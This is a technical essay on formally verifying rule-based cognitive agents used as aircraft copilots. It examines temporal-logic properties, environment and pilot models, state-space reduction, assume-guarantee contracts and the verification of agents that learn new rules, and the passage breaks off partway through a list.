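| Agent requirements | Misplaced parentheses changed how the agent should select the recommended sensor |
| Pilot "requirements" | The pilot selected a landing option one time step after the options were ready, which was too late |

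The throttle error is an ordinary programming mistake. Four of the other errors concern the exchange between the agent and the pilot: the two missing responses, the flag that stayed set and the late selection. These four are a good reason to model the pilot, because checking only the agent's navigation rules would not have covered that exchange.

The last two errors were in the requirements, so an agent that satisfied them would still have been wrong. AGREE's realizability analysis can find requirements that no component could satisfy together. But a formula with misplaced parentheses can be consistent and still mean the wrong thing, and then someone has to notice that it permits or forbids something it shouldn't.

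### What the until operator demands

AGREE's proofs apply to any agent that keeps its guarantees. To show that the Soar agent does, the team translated it for nuXmv and wrote a property for the choice of sensor:

(chosen sensor = nil) U (pilot agrees ∧ fault)

"Nil" means that the variable for the chosen sensor has no value yet. "Fault" means that the agent has selected one of the three Soar operators that report a GPS, Lidar or inertial error over its limit. So the variable must stay unset until a sensor is faulty and the pilot agrees. nuXmv proved this property. The following run also satisfies it, but would be undesirable on a real flight.

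| Step | What happens | Chosen sensor | What the property requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | All sensors agree | nil | The sensor is unset |
| 1 | The agent reports a GPS fault | nil | The sensor is unset |
| 2 | The pilot agrees while the fault operator is selected | nil | Nothing more |
| 3 | The agent chooses Lidar | Lidar | Nothing more |
| 4 | The agent changes to the inertial unit without asking | Inertial unit | Nothing more |

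The until operator is satisfied at step 2, and the property doesn't restrict what the agent does after that, including which sensor it chooses at step 3. An agent can therefore satisfy the property and still make one of the seven errors, recommending a replacement without checking its reliability.

The "until" operator also requires its second condition to occur, so the property fails on any flight where all the sensors work or the pilot rejects every warning. Since nuXmv proved the property, the checked model cannot have contained such flights. The proof therefore covers only flights on which a sensor fails and the pilot accepts a warning. That may be acceptable for checking one scenario, but it does not show that the agent leaves the sensors alone on an ordinary flight.

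Both gaps are easy to close. A weaker version of until, often written W, also accepts runs where the second condition never occurs, as long as the first always holds. To cover later switches, the verifier can write one formula for each value v of the chosen sensor: G ((chosen = v ∧ X (chosen ≠ v)) → (pilot agrees ∧ fault)). This requires an agreed fault immediately before every change. The formula would need adjusting for the translated model, where one decision takes two steps. Another property would have to require that the new sensor is reliable.

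Bhattacharyya and colleagues acknowledge that their property captures the intent of the AGREE requirement but doesn't match it exactly. One reason is that they designed the first version of the agent in parallel with the architecture model, and the two ended up with different interfaces. The AGREE requirement refers to a recommended sensor, a concept the Soar agent doesn't have. The other reason is that AGREE's temporal logic refers to earlier steps, while nuXmv's properties refer to later ones. The two logics can express the same things, but referring to a variable's previous value is awkward in nuXmv, so a common workaround is to add a variable to the model to store that value.

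Because of this mismatch, the two results together do not prove that a team with this Soar agent is safe. AGREE showed that the team is safe if the agent keeps guarantee g, and nuXmv showed that the agent satisfies a property φ, but φ does not imply g. The researchers found a real violation of g, the unchecked replacement sensor, while mapping the AGREE requirements to nuXmv. They recommend building the agent from the interface and requirements in the architecture model and keeping the agent and model consistent. This seems right, although it is harder if the agent already exists.

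### How much of the world to model

An environment model supplies the checked agent's inputs. The proof does not cover any real sequence of inputs that this model omits, just as it does not cover runs that the translation omits.

Bhattacharyya and colleagues based their environment model on the aircraft in the X-Plane simulator, including the relationship between throttle and altitude and the thresholds at which a sensor counts as faulty. They ran 24 queries for the GPS scenario and 26 for the aborted landing, the longest of which took 140 steps. When they left out the environment model, nuXmv returned counterexamples in which the throttle reached its maximum while the altitude stayed at zero. This cannot happen to a healthy aircraft in flight, so these counterexamples do not reveal a fault in the agent. In other counterexamples, the sensors went wrong and returned to normal before the agent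 had diagnosed the fault.

The second kind of counterexample deserves more attention because it can happen. A GPS signal can fade behind a building and then return. If the environment model excludes such recoveries, the proof does not cover an agent whose fault disappears partway through the diagnosis. This is exactly when Soar withdraws proposals whose conditions no longer hold. I would exclude an inconvenient run from the model only if it is physically impossible.

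An environment model can also miss faults by oversimplifying timing. In the simulator, the agent sometimes repeated an action because its previous command had not taken effect yet. The team fixed this by storing a copy of the last command. This fault cannot occur in a model where every command takes effect immediately.

In *Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Using Model Checking and Simulation*, Webster, Cameron and colleagues compared an environment model with a more detailed flight simulator. Their agent flies an unmanned aircraft that must stay at least 500 feet from other aircraft. The environment model contained the aircraft's position, speed and heading, and an intruder aircraft that approaches head-on and never gives way. The model checker confirmed that the agent met the 500-foot requirement for sensor ranges from 16,700 to 20,000 feet, checked in one-metre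 steps.

At the longest range, the two aircraft came within 1,129 feet of each other in the environment model but within 820 feet in the simulator. One cause was that the modelled aircraft changed its heading instantly. Once Webster and colleagues added the simulator's turn rate of 0.83 degrees per second, the distance in the model fell to 929 feet, and the rule still held. The remaining error of 109 feet is harmless with a limit of 500 feet, but if the limit were 900 feet, the checker would have confirmed a rule that the aircraft broke in the simulator.

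More detail in the environment model can also reduce what the checker covers. If the agent receives only a yes-or-no alarm about an intruder, the checker can try both values and explore everything the agent might do in response. In a detailed model where no intruder approaches head-on, the alarm never sounds, and the checker never reaches the rules that handle it. Webster and colleagues suggest using several environment models with different amounts of detail.

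### Beliefs instead of outcomes

In *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (2013), Dennis, Fisher and colleagues avoid modelling most of the physics by changing the property. They check that the agent always believes nothing bad is happening, G B(not bad), rather than that nothing bad ever happens, G not bad. They work out from the agent's program what information the agent can receive, and the checker tries the possible combinations of that information.

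Dennis and colleagues give the example of a robot that searches a grid of nine squares for a person buried in an earthquake. They used the checker to prove that, whatever the sensors report, if the robot never believes it sees a human, it will eventually believe it has visited every square. To conclude that the robot will find the person, they had to add three assumptions: the sensors detect a human exactly when the robot is in the same square, the robot is always where it believes it is, and the person stays still. Without the last assumption, the proof fails because the person could keep moving and never be in the same square as the robot.

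The method has three steps. Model checking shows that the agent satisfies φ, an assumption ψ describes the environment, and a logical proof shows that φ and ψ together imply the desired result ξ. If engineers learn more about the environment, they can change ψ and repeat only the logical proof. The assumptions are also visible in the theorem, whereas in a detailed environment model they may be hidden in the code.

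Verification sometimes restricts the inputs an agent can receive. In a study of satellites that fly in formation, Dennis and colleagues made the simplifying assumption that reasoning takes no time, so they let new information arrive only when the agent acted. They also wanted to prove that a satellite would reach its position despite repairable thruster failures, but covering all three thrusters made the problem too large. They therefore allowed only one to fail, and listed the permitted inputs next to the result. Even with these restrictions, the analysis found cases that simulation and testing had missed, such as a repaired thruster breaking again, and they added plans to handle them.

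Verifying properties about an agent's beliefs can leave much of the safety argument to other components. Webster and colleagues formalised three aviation rules: turn right when approaching another aircraft head-on, take all possible measures to avoid a collision, and do not fly dangerously close to other aircraft. They used the same formula for all three, which requires that whenever the agent believes there is an intruder, it eventually believes it has entered the emergency-avoidance phase. The formula doesn't specify a right turn or a distance, so the route planner has to supply both, and Webster and colleagues state that they assume it does.

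For a copilot that makes high-level choices, it makes sense to start with requirements about its beliefs and allow the widest possible range of inputs. The result then does not depend on a model of the aircraft's motion, and an impossible climb cannot produce a misleading counterexample. A rule stated in feet or seconds still needs a physical model.

### A pilot who may not answer

The pilot's contract in the urban study requires an answer exactly one step after every alert. Bhattacharyya and colleagues put the pilot's "requirements" in quotation marks because nobody can impose a guarantee on a person. They treat the requirements as expected behaviour that a simulator study with real pilots could test. The display can enforce some expectations, for example by greying out the abort button when the aircraft is not landing, but it cannot force the pilot to answer a warning.

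The contract also does not require the pilot's answer to be correct. A pilot who answers "disagree" to every warning satisfies it, and the team property holds even if the aircraft is navigating by a faulty GPS. Because the pilot has the final say, a stronger proof would need either an assumption about the pilot's judgement or a limit on the pilot's authority.

*Design and Validation of Learning Aware HMI For Learning-Enabled Increasingly Autonomous Systems* (2025) reports a two-step counterexample that the tool found in a similar model. The active sensor is unreliable at both steps, the pilot neither agrees nor disagrees, and the unreliable sensor stays active although a reliable one is available. The pilot's guarantee in the urban study had excluded this run.

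A pilot could plausibly fail to respond to a warning. *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* (Wang and Pinto, 2023) reports a finding that errors in managing cockpit tasks occurred in nearly 23% of the aviation incidents examined. These are errors in starting, monitoring, prioritising or ending tasks that compete for the pilot's attention, and leaving a warning unanswered during a difficult approach could easily be one of them.

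Several formal models of human error could replace the perfect pilot. A task model breaks an activity into actions, and a verifier can add errors to it according to their outward form, such as leaving out an action or doing it too late. The checker then determines whether any of these errors causes a property to be violated. For the copilot, this would mean allowing the pilot to answer "agree", answer "disagree" or give no answer at every step. This is the simplest option and needs no theory of why the pilot stays silent.

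A cognitive model represents why a person makes errors, so the errors can arise from the model without being listed in advance. Wang and Pinto note that such models are more complex and therefore harder to verify. Other researchers model what the pilot thinks the machine is doing and compare it with what the machine is doing. A difference between the two is called mode confusion. In the copilot scenario, the pilot might believe that the agent has already switched to Lidar when it is still waiting for an answer. The comparison depends on an accurate model of the pilot's beliefs, which remains difficult to extract from a real person.

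Some researchers assign probabilities to errors and calculate how likely a failure is within a given time. This approach is suitable for modelling a pilot who usually answers but sometimes doesn't. However, Wang and Pinto find that the formal models they survey offer little support for representing uncertainty, and they describe formal models of workload as relatively unexplored.

A verifier can make the assumption less demanding without a theory of workload. Suppose the pilot answers within k steps of a warning, while the sensor stays unreliable and the agent keeps recommending a reliable alternative. Then the unreliable sensor stays active for at most k steps unless the pilot disagrees. The original contract is the case k = 1. Engineers can measure response times in a simulator, choose k accordingly, and check whether the aircraft can safely fly on bad position data for that long. If it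 cannot, they have to change the design, for example by letting the agent switch sensors on its own after a time limit, which would weaken the rule that the pilot always decides.

### If the assumptions hold

Every proof about the copilot establishes a conditional of the form (T ∧ E ∧ P) → φ. T is the assumption that the translated model includes every run of the agent, E is the assumption that the environment model includes every input sequence that can occur, and P is the pilot's guarantee. If the pilot misses a warning, P is false and the implication remains true, but we can no longer use it to conclude that φ holds on that flight.

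In *ScenicProver* (2025), a framework for verifying systems with learned components, a run satisfies a contract with assumption A and guarantee G exactly when A → G is true on that run. (G here is the guarantee, not the temporal operator.) The framework also defines the probability that a run satisfies the contract, which can rise because the assumption fails more often. Suppose the contract assumes that the pilot answers every warning. If the pilot does so on 90% of flights, and the guarantee holds on 95% of those, the contract is satisfied on 95.5% of all flights: the 85.5% on which both hold, plus the 10% on which the assumption fails. If the pilot answers every warning on only half of the flights, and the guarantee still holds on 95% of those, the figure rises to 97.5%. An engineer who reports such a figure should therefore also report how often the assumption held.

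## Keeping the number of states manageable

A proof covers more flights if the model allows the pilot to stay silent and the GPS signal to fade and recover. But each added possibility multiplies the number of states the model checker has to visit, a problem called state-space explosion. For cognitive agents, the growth seems to depend less on the number of rules than on the number of different situations the agents can encounter.

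### Seventeen variables

The take-off model that Bhattacharyya and colleagues published has 17 variables. Counting its states requires a range for each variable, and the ranges in this table are assumptions.

| Variables | Assumed number of values | Combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Eight yes-or-no variables, such as "landing", "abort landing" and "air brake" | 2 each | 2⁸ = 256 |
| Operator name, state name, flight mode | 12, 6 and 3 | 216 |
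| Throttle, altitude, airspeed, distance to target, target altitude, target speed | 100 each | 100⁶ = 10¹² |

The product is about 5.5 × 10¹⁶ states. A checker that visits a million states a second would need about 1,750 years to visit them all. The six numbers account for nearly all of this size, because they have 10¹² combinations. If three regions are enough for each number, for instance a throttle below, at or above 0.9, there are only 3⁶ = 729 combinations. The total then falls to about 40 million states, which the same checker could visit in 40 seconds.

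This gain is easily lost. The property about the choice of sensor refers to the pilot's decision and the sensor in use, neither of which is among the 17 variables. Adding the decision, with three values (none, agree, disagree), and the sensor, with four (none, GPS, Lidar, inertial unit), increases the number of states from 40 million to 484 million.

How much a second agent of the same size adds depends mainly on how many variables the two share. If they share none, adding the second squares the number of combinations, giving 1.6 × 10¹⁵, which would take about 50 years to check at the same speed. Two agents on one aircraft would share the eleven variables that connect them to it, so the second agent would add only its six internal variables. These multiply the number of combinations for one agent by 1,728, giving about 70 billion, which would take 19 hours to check.

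### What the published checks reached

These figures are upper limits, because a checker visits only the states it can reach from the start. Bhattacharyya and colleagues report run lengths rather than state counts. Their queries on the GPS scenario took between 6 and 67 steps, and those on the aborted landing took between 44 and 140. At two model steps per decision, the longest run covers at most 70 decisions.

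Other groups counted states. Langenfeld and colleagues ran Uppaal on ACT-R models, and Dennis and colleagues ran AJPF on their satellite agents. *Verifying Multi-Agent Programs by Model Checking*, by Bordini, Fisher and colleagues, uses a pair of cleaning robots to compare Spin, which checks a separately written model, with Java PathFinder (JPF), which executes the program.

| Agent | Checker | States | Time |
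|---|---|---|---|
| Addition by counting, 1,000 facts in memory, 9 steps | Uppaal | 165 | 2.7 s |
| The same with 999 steps | Uppaal | 29,931 | 254.8 s |
| Addition with 1,000 rules instead of facts | Uppaal | 17,230 | 11.9 s |
| Human spatial reasoning, about 40 rules | Uppaal | 701 | 0.15 s |
| Satellite, no thruster can fail | AJPF | 33 | 10 s |
| Satellite, one thruster can fail | AJPF | 2,890 | 7 min 19 s |
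| Satellite, any of three thrusters can fail | AJPF | 16,609 | 1 h 18 min 42 s |
| Lead satellite that changes the formation | AJPF | 3,333 | 1 h 5 min 21 s |
| Two cleaning robots | Spin | 333,413 | 65.8 s |
| Two cleaning robots | JPF | 236,946 | 18 h 49 min |

The ACT-R results are encouraging, but they show only that a large rule set is manageable when the task leads the agent along one path. A thousand rules took twelve seconds on a laptop, and going from 100 rules to 1,000 raised the number of states by less than half. The task was addition, which has a single right answer, and nothing unexpected can happen in the agent's surroundings. With n facts in memory and the largest sum they permit, all five published state counts equal 30n − 69, so each further counting step adds 30 states and the possible runs hardly diverge. Ten times as many facts took a hundred times as long, though, because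 every step also has to check every memory item.

The satellite agent's state count depends on its surroundings. Each time the agent acts, the checker tries every permitted combination of incoming beliefs, and the belief that a thruster is broken may be added or removed. The count rises from 33 states to thousands, although the agent's program stays the same. Part of this growth comes from the properties, which differ between the rows. A checker of this kind turns the property into a small automaton that tracks the run, then explores pairs of an agent state and an automaton state. Every assumption in the property enlarges that automaton. With repair assumptions for all three thrusters, it became too large to construct in reasonable time.

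The cleaning robots work on a five-by-five grid. One robot looks for garbage and carries it to the other, which burns it. Two pieces of garbage may lie anywhere on the grid, and the first robot's arm can fail twice before it grips a piece. Spin checked about 5,000 states a second, and JPF checked 3.5. The satellite checks in the table ran at about 0.9 to 6.6 states a second, though rates for different programs are only roughly comparable. The copilot's 40 million states would take 133 days at JPF's rate and a little over two hours at Spin's.

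Dennis, Fisher and Webster, in *Using Agent JPF to Build Models for Other Model Checkers*, attribute the slowness to building the state graph, since a single transition can require executing a lot of Java. They therefore have AJPF build the graph once and export it to Spin or the probabilistic checker Prism, which can then check multiple properties on it. The process from the agent's code to the result remains automatic, but it now includes a second tool. A certification authority may want that tool shown to be correct, which can be expensive.

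Verification is still a long way from handling deployed agents. The engine-failure copilot had fifteen rules, while Mili and colleagues estimate that models of a single task have thousands. The addition experiment had a thousand rules, but they were near-copies of one another, one for each number. The gap in the number of possible inputs is probably worse. A copilot that receives twenty yes-or-no alerts can face 2²⁰, or about a million, combinations at every decision. Trying each one once, at 3.5 states a second, would take three and a half days.

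### Checking the decision-maker alone

The easiest way to reduce the number of states is to design the system so that the agent receives simpler inputs. In the satellites, a program called the abstraction engine sits between the sensors and the agent. For each thruster, it receives five measurements: the pressure in two incoming fuel lines, the output pressure, the current and the voltage. If the output pressure drops below 1, it gives the agent the belief that the thruster is broken. The checker then handles one yes-or-no fact instead of five measurements. Because the abstraction engine is the only source of such beliefs, the verifier can find the complete list of possible inputs in the engine's code.

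The price is that somebody has to verify the abstraction engine separately. Dennis and colleagues also built a cruise-control agent, using a safety rule that Loos, Platzer and Nistor had proved with a theorem prover for continuous motion. The agent may accelerate only if the car is a safe distance behind the one in front. Dennis and colleagues print the condition as

x_f + v_f²/(2b) + (A/b + 1)(A/2)ε² < x_l + v_l²/(2B)

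where x and v are the positions and speeds of the following and leading cars, A is the greatest acceleration, b the braking that the follower can count on, B the hardest braking of the leader, and ε the longest reaction time. AJPF confirmed that the agent accelerates only when it believes "safe".

The printed formula seems to be missing a term. If A is zero, it omits the distance that the follower covers before it starts to brake, which is εv_f, or 30 metres at 30 metres per second with a reaction time of one second. Working through the equations of motion shows that the missing term is (A/b + 1)εv_f, on the left-hand side. This may be a printing error, and it doesn't affect what AJPF proved. But the check of the agent would have given the same result if the car had computed "safe" with the wrong formula.

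Separation can also add combinations of inputs that never occur. For example, the checker explored cases in which the driver brakes and accelerates at once. Dennis and colleagues were unsure whether to count these cases as excess, since a faulty sensor might well report them.

### Cutting numbers into regions

If some numbers have to stay in the model, the verifier can group their values into regions, which is a form of abstraction. The smaller model has a transition from region a to region b whenever at least one value in a can change to a value in b. Every run of the original model then has a counterpart in the smaller one, so proofs carry over to the original. However, the smaller model may also have runs that the original doesn't.

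Suppose an aircraft climbs 100 feet per step from 0 to 1,000 feet, and the verifier groups the altitudes into three regions: ground (0), climbing (100 to 900) and cruise (1,000). The step from 100 to 200 feet stays within "climbing", so the simplified model has a transition from "climbing" to itself, which it can repeat forever. The checker therefore rejects the property "the aircraft eventually reaches cruise" and returns a counterexample that goes from ground to climbing and stays there forever. This counterexample is called spurious because the aircraft in the original model reaches cruise after ten steps. Verifiers can recognise it by filling in real altitudes along the run, because the altitude after 900 must be 1,000, which is not in "climbing".

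The usual fix is to split a region. This works well when a region contains both values that satisfy a rule's condition and values that don't. For example, a throttle region from 0.5 to 1.0 does not determine whether the condition "below 0.9" holds, so the model has to allow both outcomes and may start a take-off at 0.95. Splitting the region at 0.9 solves this. Splitting does not help with the endless climb, because any region that contains two successive altitudes has a loop of its own, so the verifier would have to split down to single altitudes again. It is better to add the assumption that a climb ends and list it with the other assumptions about the aircraft.

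The constants in the rules and properties are the natural places to divide a variable's range into regions. Three regions are a sensible minimum for the throttle because the real agent's fault occurred at exactly 0.9, so that value needs its own region. Where the rules only compare two numbers with each other, the result of the comparison can replace both. For example, the nine combinations of altitude and target altitude can be reduced to three cases, with the altitude below, at or above the target. Doing the same for speed and target speed as well reduces the copilot's 40 million combinations to about 4.5 million. However, the model no longer records how far the aircraft is from its target, so after each climbing step it has to allow for the aircraft being either still below the target or at it.

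### Formulas instead of single states

The model checker nuXmv represents sets of states as formulas. For example, "flight mode is vertical and throttle < 0.9" describes infinitely many states if the throttle is a real number. From a formula for the current set, the checker computes a formula for all states the model can reach in one more step, adds those states to the set, and repeats this until the set stops growing. It can store these sets as compact graphs if the variables have finite ranges. For integers and real numbers, it uses an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a formula with arithmetic has a solution.

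Sometimes checking a single step is enough to prove a property. One invariant that Bhattacharyya and colleagues checked is that the throttle never exceeds 1.0. Suppose it starts at zero and the only rule that raises it adds 0.1 when it is below 0.9. The verifier uses the solver to look for a number t with t ≤ 1, t < 0.9 and t + 0.1 > 1. No such number exists. Since the limit holds at the start and no step can break it, it holds on runs of any length. If the rule's test were t < 0.95, the solver would find a value such as 0.92, which the rule would raise to 1.02.

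This kind of argument, called induction, can fail for a property that is true. Suppose the flaps must be out during landing, and the agent goes from descent to landing without touching the flaps, because an earlier rule has always put them out by then. The solver finds a descent with the flaps in, followed by a landing with the flaps in. The agent can never reach the first of these states, but the property doesn't rule it out. The verifier, or an algorithm that searches for such additions, has to add "the flaps are out during descent" to the property. With unlimited integers or real numbers, no method succeeds in every case, and a checker may run indefinitely. The compact graphs for finite ranges can also grow too large, and it is hard to predict for which agents.

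### Bounds on the run, the memory and the surroundings

Bounded search looks only for violations within k steps. The verifier writes k copies of the transition relation T into one formula and asks the solver for a solution:

Init(s₀) ∧ T(s₀, s₁) ∧ … ∧ T(sₖ₋₁, sₖ) ∧ "φ fails on this run"

For 17 variables and 140 steps, the formula contains 141 copies of each variable, or 2,397 in all. A solution is a counterexample, usually a short one that is easy to read. The absence of a solution shows only that the first k steps are free of violations. The shortest query on the aborted landing took 44 steps, so a bound of 40 would probably have produced a clean result that gave little information about the landing. Bounded search would also miss an overflow of the engine-failure copilot's idle counter, which needs thousands of uneventful cycles, more than any practical k. Bounded search suits the early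 stages, when the agent still has many faults. It becomes a proof only if the verifier can also show that k steps are enough to reach every reachable state, or combines the search with induction.

A second kind of bound keeps the agent's memory finite. Bordini and colleagues defined a restricted version of AgentSpeak in which the verifier sets in advance how many beliefs, waiting events, active plans, unexecuted actions and unread messages an agent may have at a time. If an agent needs more active plans than the limit allows, an assertion fails and the check stops with an error. This is much safer than silently dropping the extra plans. A Soar translator could limit working memory the same way.

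Restricting the environment shortens verification the most, but it also leaves the most behaviour unchecked. When Bordini and colleagues put the two pieces of garbage on fixed squares, verification time fell from 65.8 to 5.25 seconds with Spin, and from almost nineteen hours to 77 seconds with JPF. However, this check covers only one of the 300 ways to place two pieces on different squares. An early version of the first robot misbehaved when it found garbage while carrying another piece to the incinerator. Spin and JPF could expose such a fault when they tried every placement. With the fixed squares, the situation doesn't arise, because neither piece lies between the other and the incinerator.

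### Rules and orders that cannot matter

Property-based slicing removes the parts of an agent that do not affect the property being checked. The verifier starts with the variables in the property, adds the rules that change them and the variables in those rules' conditions, and repeats this for each new variable until nothing new appears. It can then remove everything else. Suppose a property about the GPS warning does not depend on the flaps, the air brake, the target speed or the distance to the target. Two of these variables are yes-or-no and two have three regions, so removing them divides the 40 million combinations by 36, leaving 1.1 million. Bordini and colleagues developed a slicing algorithm for AgentSpeak that does not change whether the chosen property holds, and reported a significant reduction.

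Slicing is less promising for Soar because all proposed operators compete for selection. A rule about the flaps can delay the GPS warning by being selected first, so the slice has to include that rule. A deadline counted in steps causes a similar problem in any agent, since removing rules can make the rest happen sooner. One query on the urban copilot concerned a switch to Lidar within a count of five, and a slice could meet that deadline when the whole agent would miss it. Slicing also conflicts with building the state graph once and exporting it. As Dennis and colleagues point out, a graph used to check many properties cannot omit details just because one property does not need them. Exporting the graph is likely to be the better choice when there are many properties to check.

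With two or more agents, the checker also has to cover the different orders in which they can act. In the Spin model of the cleaning robots, each reasoning cycle consists of four indivisible parts, so two robots can interleave one cycle each in 70 ways. If no part of one robot's cycle affects the other robot, all 70 orders lead to the same result and the checker needs to check only one. Spin applies this shortcut, called partial order reduction, automatically.

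It has to keep the orders that make a difference, and these can be surprising. Bordini and colleagues expected that whenever the first robot believes there is garbage on its square, garbage will later lie at the incinerator. The property failed because the second robot can burn the last piece as soon as the first delivers it. The first robot then still believes for a moment that there is garbage on its square, but none is left to arrive at the incinerator.

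### Checking the parts separately

None of these methods removes the multiplication between components. Contracts can, if the verifier checks each component on its own and combines the results by logic. Let M₁ and M₂ be two components, and M₁ ∥ M₂ the system in which they run together. The simplest rule has two premises:

1. Every run of M₁ satisfies A → G₁.
2. Every run of M₂ satisfies G₁ → G₂.

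It follows that every run of M₁ ∥ M₂ satisfies A → G₂. Suppose A holds on a joint run. Restricted to the variables of M₁, the run is a run of M₁, so G₁ holds by the first premise. Restricted to the variables of M₂, it is a run of M₂, so G₂ holds by the second premise. The argument is valid only if the joint system can restrict what each component does but never add to it. This condition fails if, for example, M₂ can overwrite a variable that only M₁ can change in the model of M₁.

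The checker now handles the sum of the two state spaces instead of their product. For two separate copilots with 40 million states each, this means 80 million states instead of 1.6 × 10¹⁵. This is how AGREE proved nine properties of the urban copilot's team without exploring the Soar agent.

Dennis and colleagues used the same idea for two rescue robots, one that searches for a buried person and one that lifts rubble. Model checking showed that the searcher sends a message whenever it has found someone, and that the lifter frees the person whenever it receives such a message. Assuming that messages arrive, they used an automatic prover for temporal logic to derive that whenever the searcher finds someone, the lifter comes to believe that the person has been freed.

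In a more realistic version, the lifter keeps removing rubble until its sensors indicate that the area is clear. The checker could then show only that the lifter will form the intention to free the person, because no program can guarantee that the rubble will run out. To recover the earlier conclusion, Dennis and colleagues had to assume that the intention eventually leads to a clear area. The logic is sound, but the assumption covers most of what makes the rescue difficult.

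### Circular and over-strong assumptions

The simple rule no longer applies when components depend on each other, as they often do. Suppose that, under their contracts, the agent presents alternative routes if the pilot ever asks for them, and the pilot asks for them if the agent ever presents some. A careless verifier uses each guarantee to discharge the other contract's assumption and wrongly concludes that the pilot will ask and the agent will present routes. If each waits for the other to begin, both contracts hold, but the pilot never asks and the agent never presents any routes.

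Two guarantees can depend on each other if each depends only on the other having held at earlier steps. The verifier must show that both guarantees hold at step 0, and that if both have held at every step before t, each holds at step t. By induction, both then hold at all steps. The urban copilot's contracts fit this pattern because the pilot's answer depends on what the agent reported one step earlier. The same induction does not work for liveness properties, because there is no first step at which a liveness property is violated. For these, the verifier needs either an additional argument about who moves first or a deadline that turns the liveness property into a safety property.

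An assumption can also be stronger than what the other component guarantees. If the agent's proof assumes an answer after one step and the pilot's contract promises one within three, both components may pass their own checks, but the combined argument is invalid. A tool can detect this by testing whether the promise implies the assumption. In the extreme case, the assumption contradicts itself, such as by requiring the pilot to agree and disagree at the same time. No run satisfies such an assumption, so the component that relies on it fulfils its contract whatever it does.

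The satellite formation verified by Dennis and colleagues has such a gap. They checked the lead satellite and a follower separately, with 1,381 and 472 states. A joint check with four followers could have needed up to 1,381 × 472⁴ states, or about 7 × 10¹³. The leader's proof assumes that every follower it has sent to a position eventually reports that it is there. The follower's proof guarantees this report only if its planning and manoeuvre succeed. To save time, Dennis and colleagues left thruster failures out of the formation checks. If a thruster fails beyond repair, the follower abandons the manoeuvre and never sends the report, so the leader's proof does not cover what the formation does next. They state this restriction, but it excludes one of the situations in which a formation most needs a correct leader.

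### Inside a single agent

Contracts need boundaries between components, and a Soar agent has few because all its rules read and write the same working memory. AGREE could separate the copilot from the pilot and the sensors, but nuXmv still had to check the copilot as a whole. For an agent with thousands of rules, the number of states would again become unmanageable.

The agent could be divided according to the phases of the flight. Bhattacharyya and colleagues sort their rules into seven groups: initialisation, error detection, unreliable sensor, landing, aborted landing, final touchdown and idling. A verifier could give most groups a contract stating what must be true when the group starts and when it finishes. For example, the aborted-landing group would have to guarantee that the "abort landing" flag is off when it finishes, and the landing group would assume this. The real agent left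 that flag on, so checking the aborted-landing rules alone would have found the fault. Error detection is harder to fit in because its rules have to work during every phase, so each of the other contracts would have to allow for interruptions.

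## Verifying an agent that learns new rules and preferences

All the methods so far check one fixed rule set. If the agent keeps learning after the check, how much of the proof still holds depends on what the learning changes. Soar can add a rule, which may create new transitions in the model or block old ones. It can also adjust the numbers it uses to rank operators, which leaves the agent with the same choices but changes how often it makes them. In the mildest case, learning changes only a constant in one rule's condition, such as the sensor error at which a copilot warns the pilot.

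### How Soar learns a rule

Soar learns rules by chunking, which starts from an impasse. Suppose the copilot cannot tell whether the GPS is at fault. It opens a substate, compares the three sensors in pairs over several cycles, and concludes that the GPS is unreliable because the other two sensors agree with each other but not with the GPS. When the agent writes this result to the state above, Soar traces back through the rules that fired in the substate and collects the facts from the upper state that they depended on. These facts become the conditions of a new rule, and the result becomes its action. The next time the sensors disagree in this way, the new rule fires and the agent reaches the conclusion in one step, without an impasse.

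According to *Procedural Knowledge Learning*, a page of Soar's documentation, Soar uses a new rule immediately, without waiting for the impasse to end. Most agents with chunking on learn rules all the time. Chunking is off by default, so an agent learns rules only if its programmer turns chunking on.

Even a correct learned rule can invalidate a proof, because it can compress hundreds of rule firings into one. In the example, the agent would not have warned the pilot if the GPS signal had recovered during the comparison. With the learned rule, it warns at once, even about brief glitches. A property that depends on the number of steps or limits unnecessary warnings can therefore fail.

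A learned rule can also be wrong because the trace missed a condition. The documentation describes an operator with a "worst" preference, which Soar selects only after all the others. Suppose the copilot tries to compare the GPS with Lidar, then with the inertial unit, and as a last resort assumes that the GPS is right. This conclusion is reasonable only because both comparisons were impossible. But the preference ensured that the assumption came last, and none of the rules that produced the conclusion tests whether a comparison was possible. Traditional chunking ignored such preferences, so the copilot would learn to declare the GPS right without attempting a comparison. The newer algorithm also traces back through the preferences that were necessary for the selection and adds their conditions to the learned rule.

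The newer algorithm also learns far fewer rules, because it replaces exact numbers with variables and limits on their values. The same arithmetic agent learned 1,263 rules in Soar 9.4 and 8 in Soar 9.6. An engineer can read eight rules in an afternoon, but each applies in many situations the agent has never met, so a mistake in one would have wider effects.

### Up to 2^k rule sets

If learning can add any of k rules, the aircraft may fly with any of up to 2^k rule sets. Eight possible rules give 256 sets, and 1,263 give about 10³⁸⁰. Checking only the largest set, which contains all k rules, is enough if a rule can only add transitions, since every run of a smaller set is then also a run of the largest one.

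Soar rules can also block choices, and then the shortcut fails. Suppose learned rule r₁ proposes switching to Lidar without a warning, and learned rule r₂ prohibits that switch. The agent is safe with both rules or neither, but unsafe if it has learned r₁ and not yet r₂.

One model can still cover all the sets. The verifier gives each possible learned rule a yes-or-no variable for whether the agent has learned it, adds this variable to the rule's conditions, and lets it change from no to yes at any step. The checker then also covers rules learned mid-flight. The k extra variables multiply the number of states by up to 2^k, so this method suits a handful of rules. It also requires a list of the possible rules in advance, which chunking doesn't provide because Soar builds its rules from whatever situations the agent encounters.

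### Learning on the ground

The simplest solution is to verify the agent after it has learned its rules and switch learning off before the flight. *Verification of Decision Procedures Modeled in Intelligent Agents* does this with a checklist agent. The verification doesn't depend on how the agent learned the rules, so even an unreliable learning method is acceptable if the rules it produces pass. This is the right choice when the task is the same for every pilot and aircraft.

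Freezing an agent has to include every part that learns. Laird's diagram of Soar contains separate learning modules for rules, operator preferences, facts and past episodes. If the engineer switches off chunking but leaves reinforcement learning on, the preferences keep changing. A newly stored fact can also cause an old rule to match in a new situation. The manufacturer can still improve a frozen agent by letting a copy learn on the ground, verifying the copy and releasing it as a new version.

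### A threshold as an unknown constant

Some learning has to take place in use, because nobody knows the pilot's preferences beforehand. If the learner changes only a number, the verifier can check every value at once. Take a copilot that receives a position error e between 0 and 20 and warns the pilot when e ≥ θ, where the threshold θ depends on which warnings the pilot has accepted before. Errors below 5 are normal, and errors of 15 or more are dangerous. The verifier declares θ as a constant with an unknown value, subject only to 5 ≤ θ ≤ 15, and checks two properties:

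- G (e ≥ 15 → warn)
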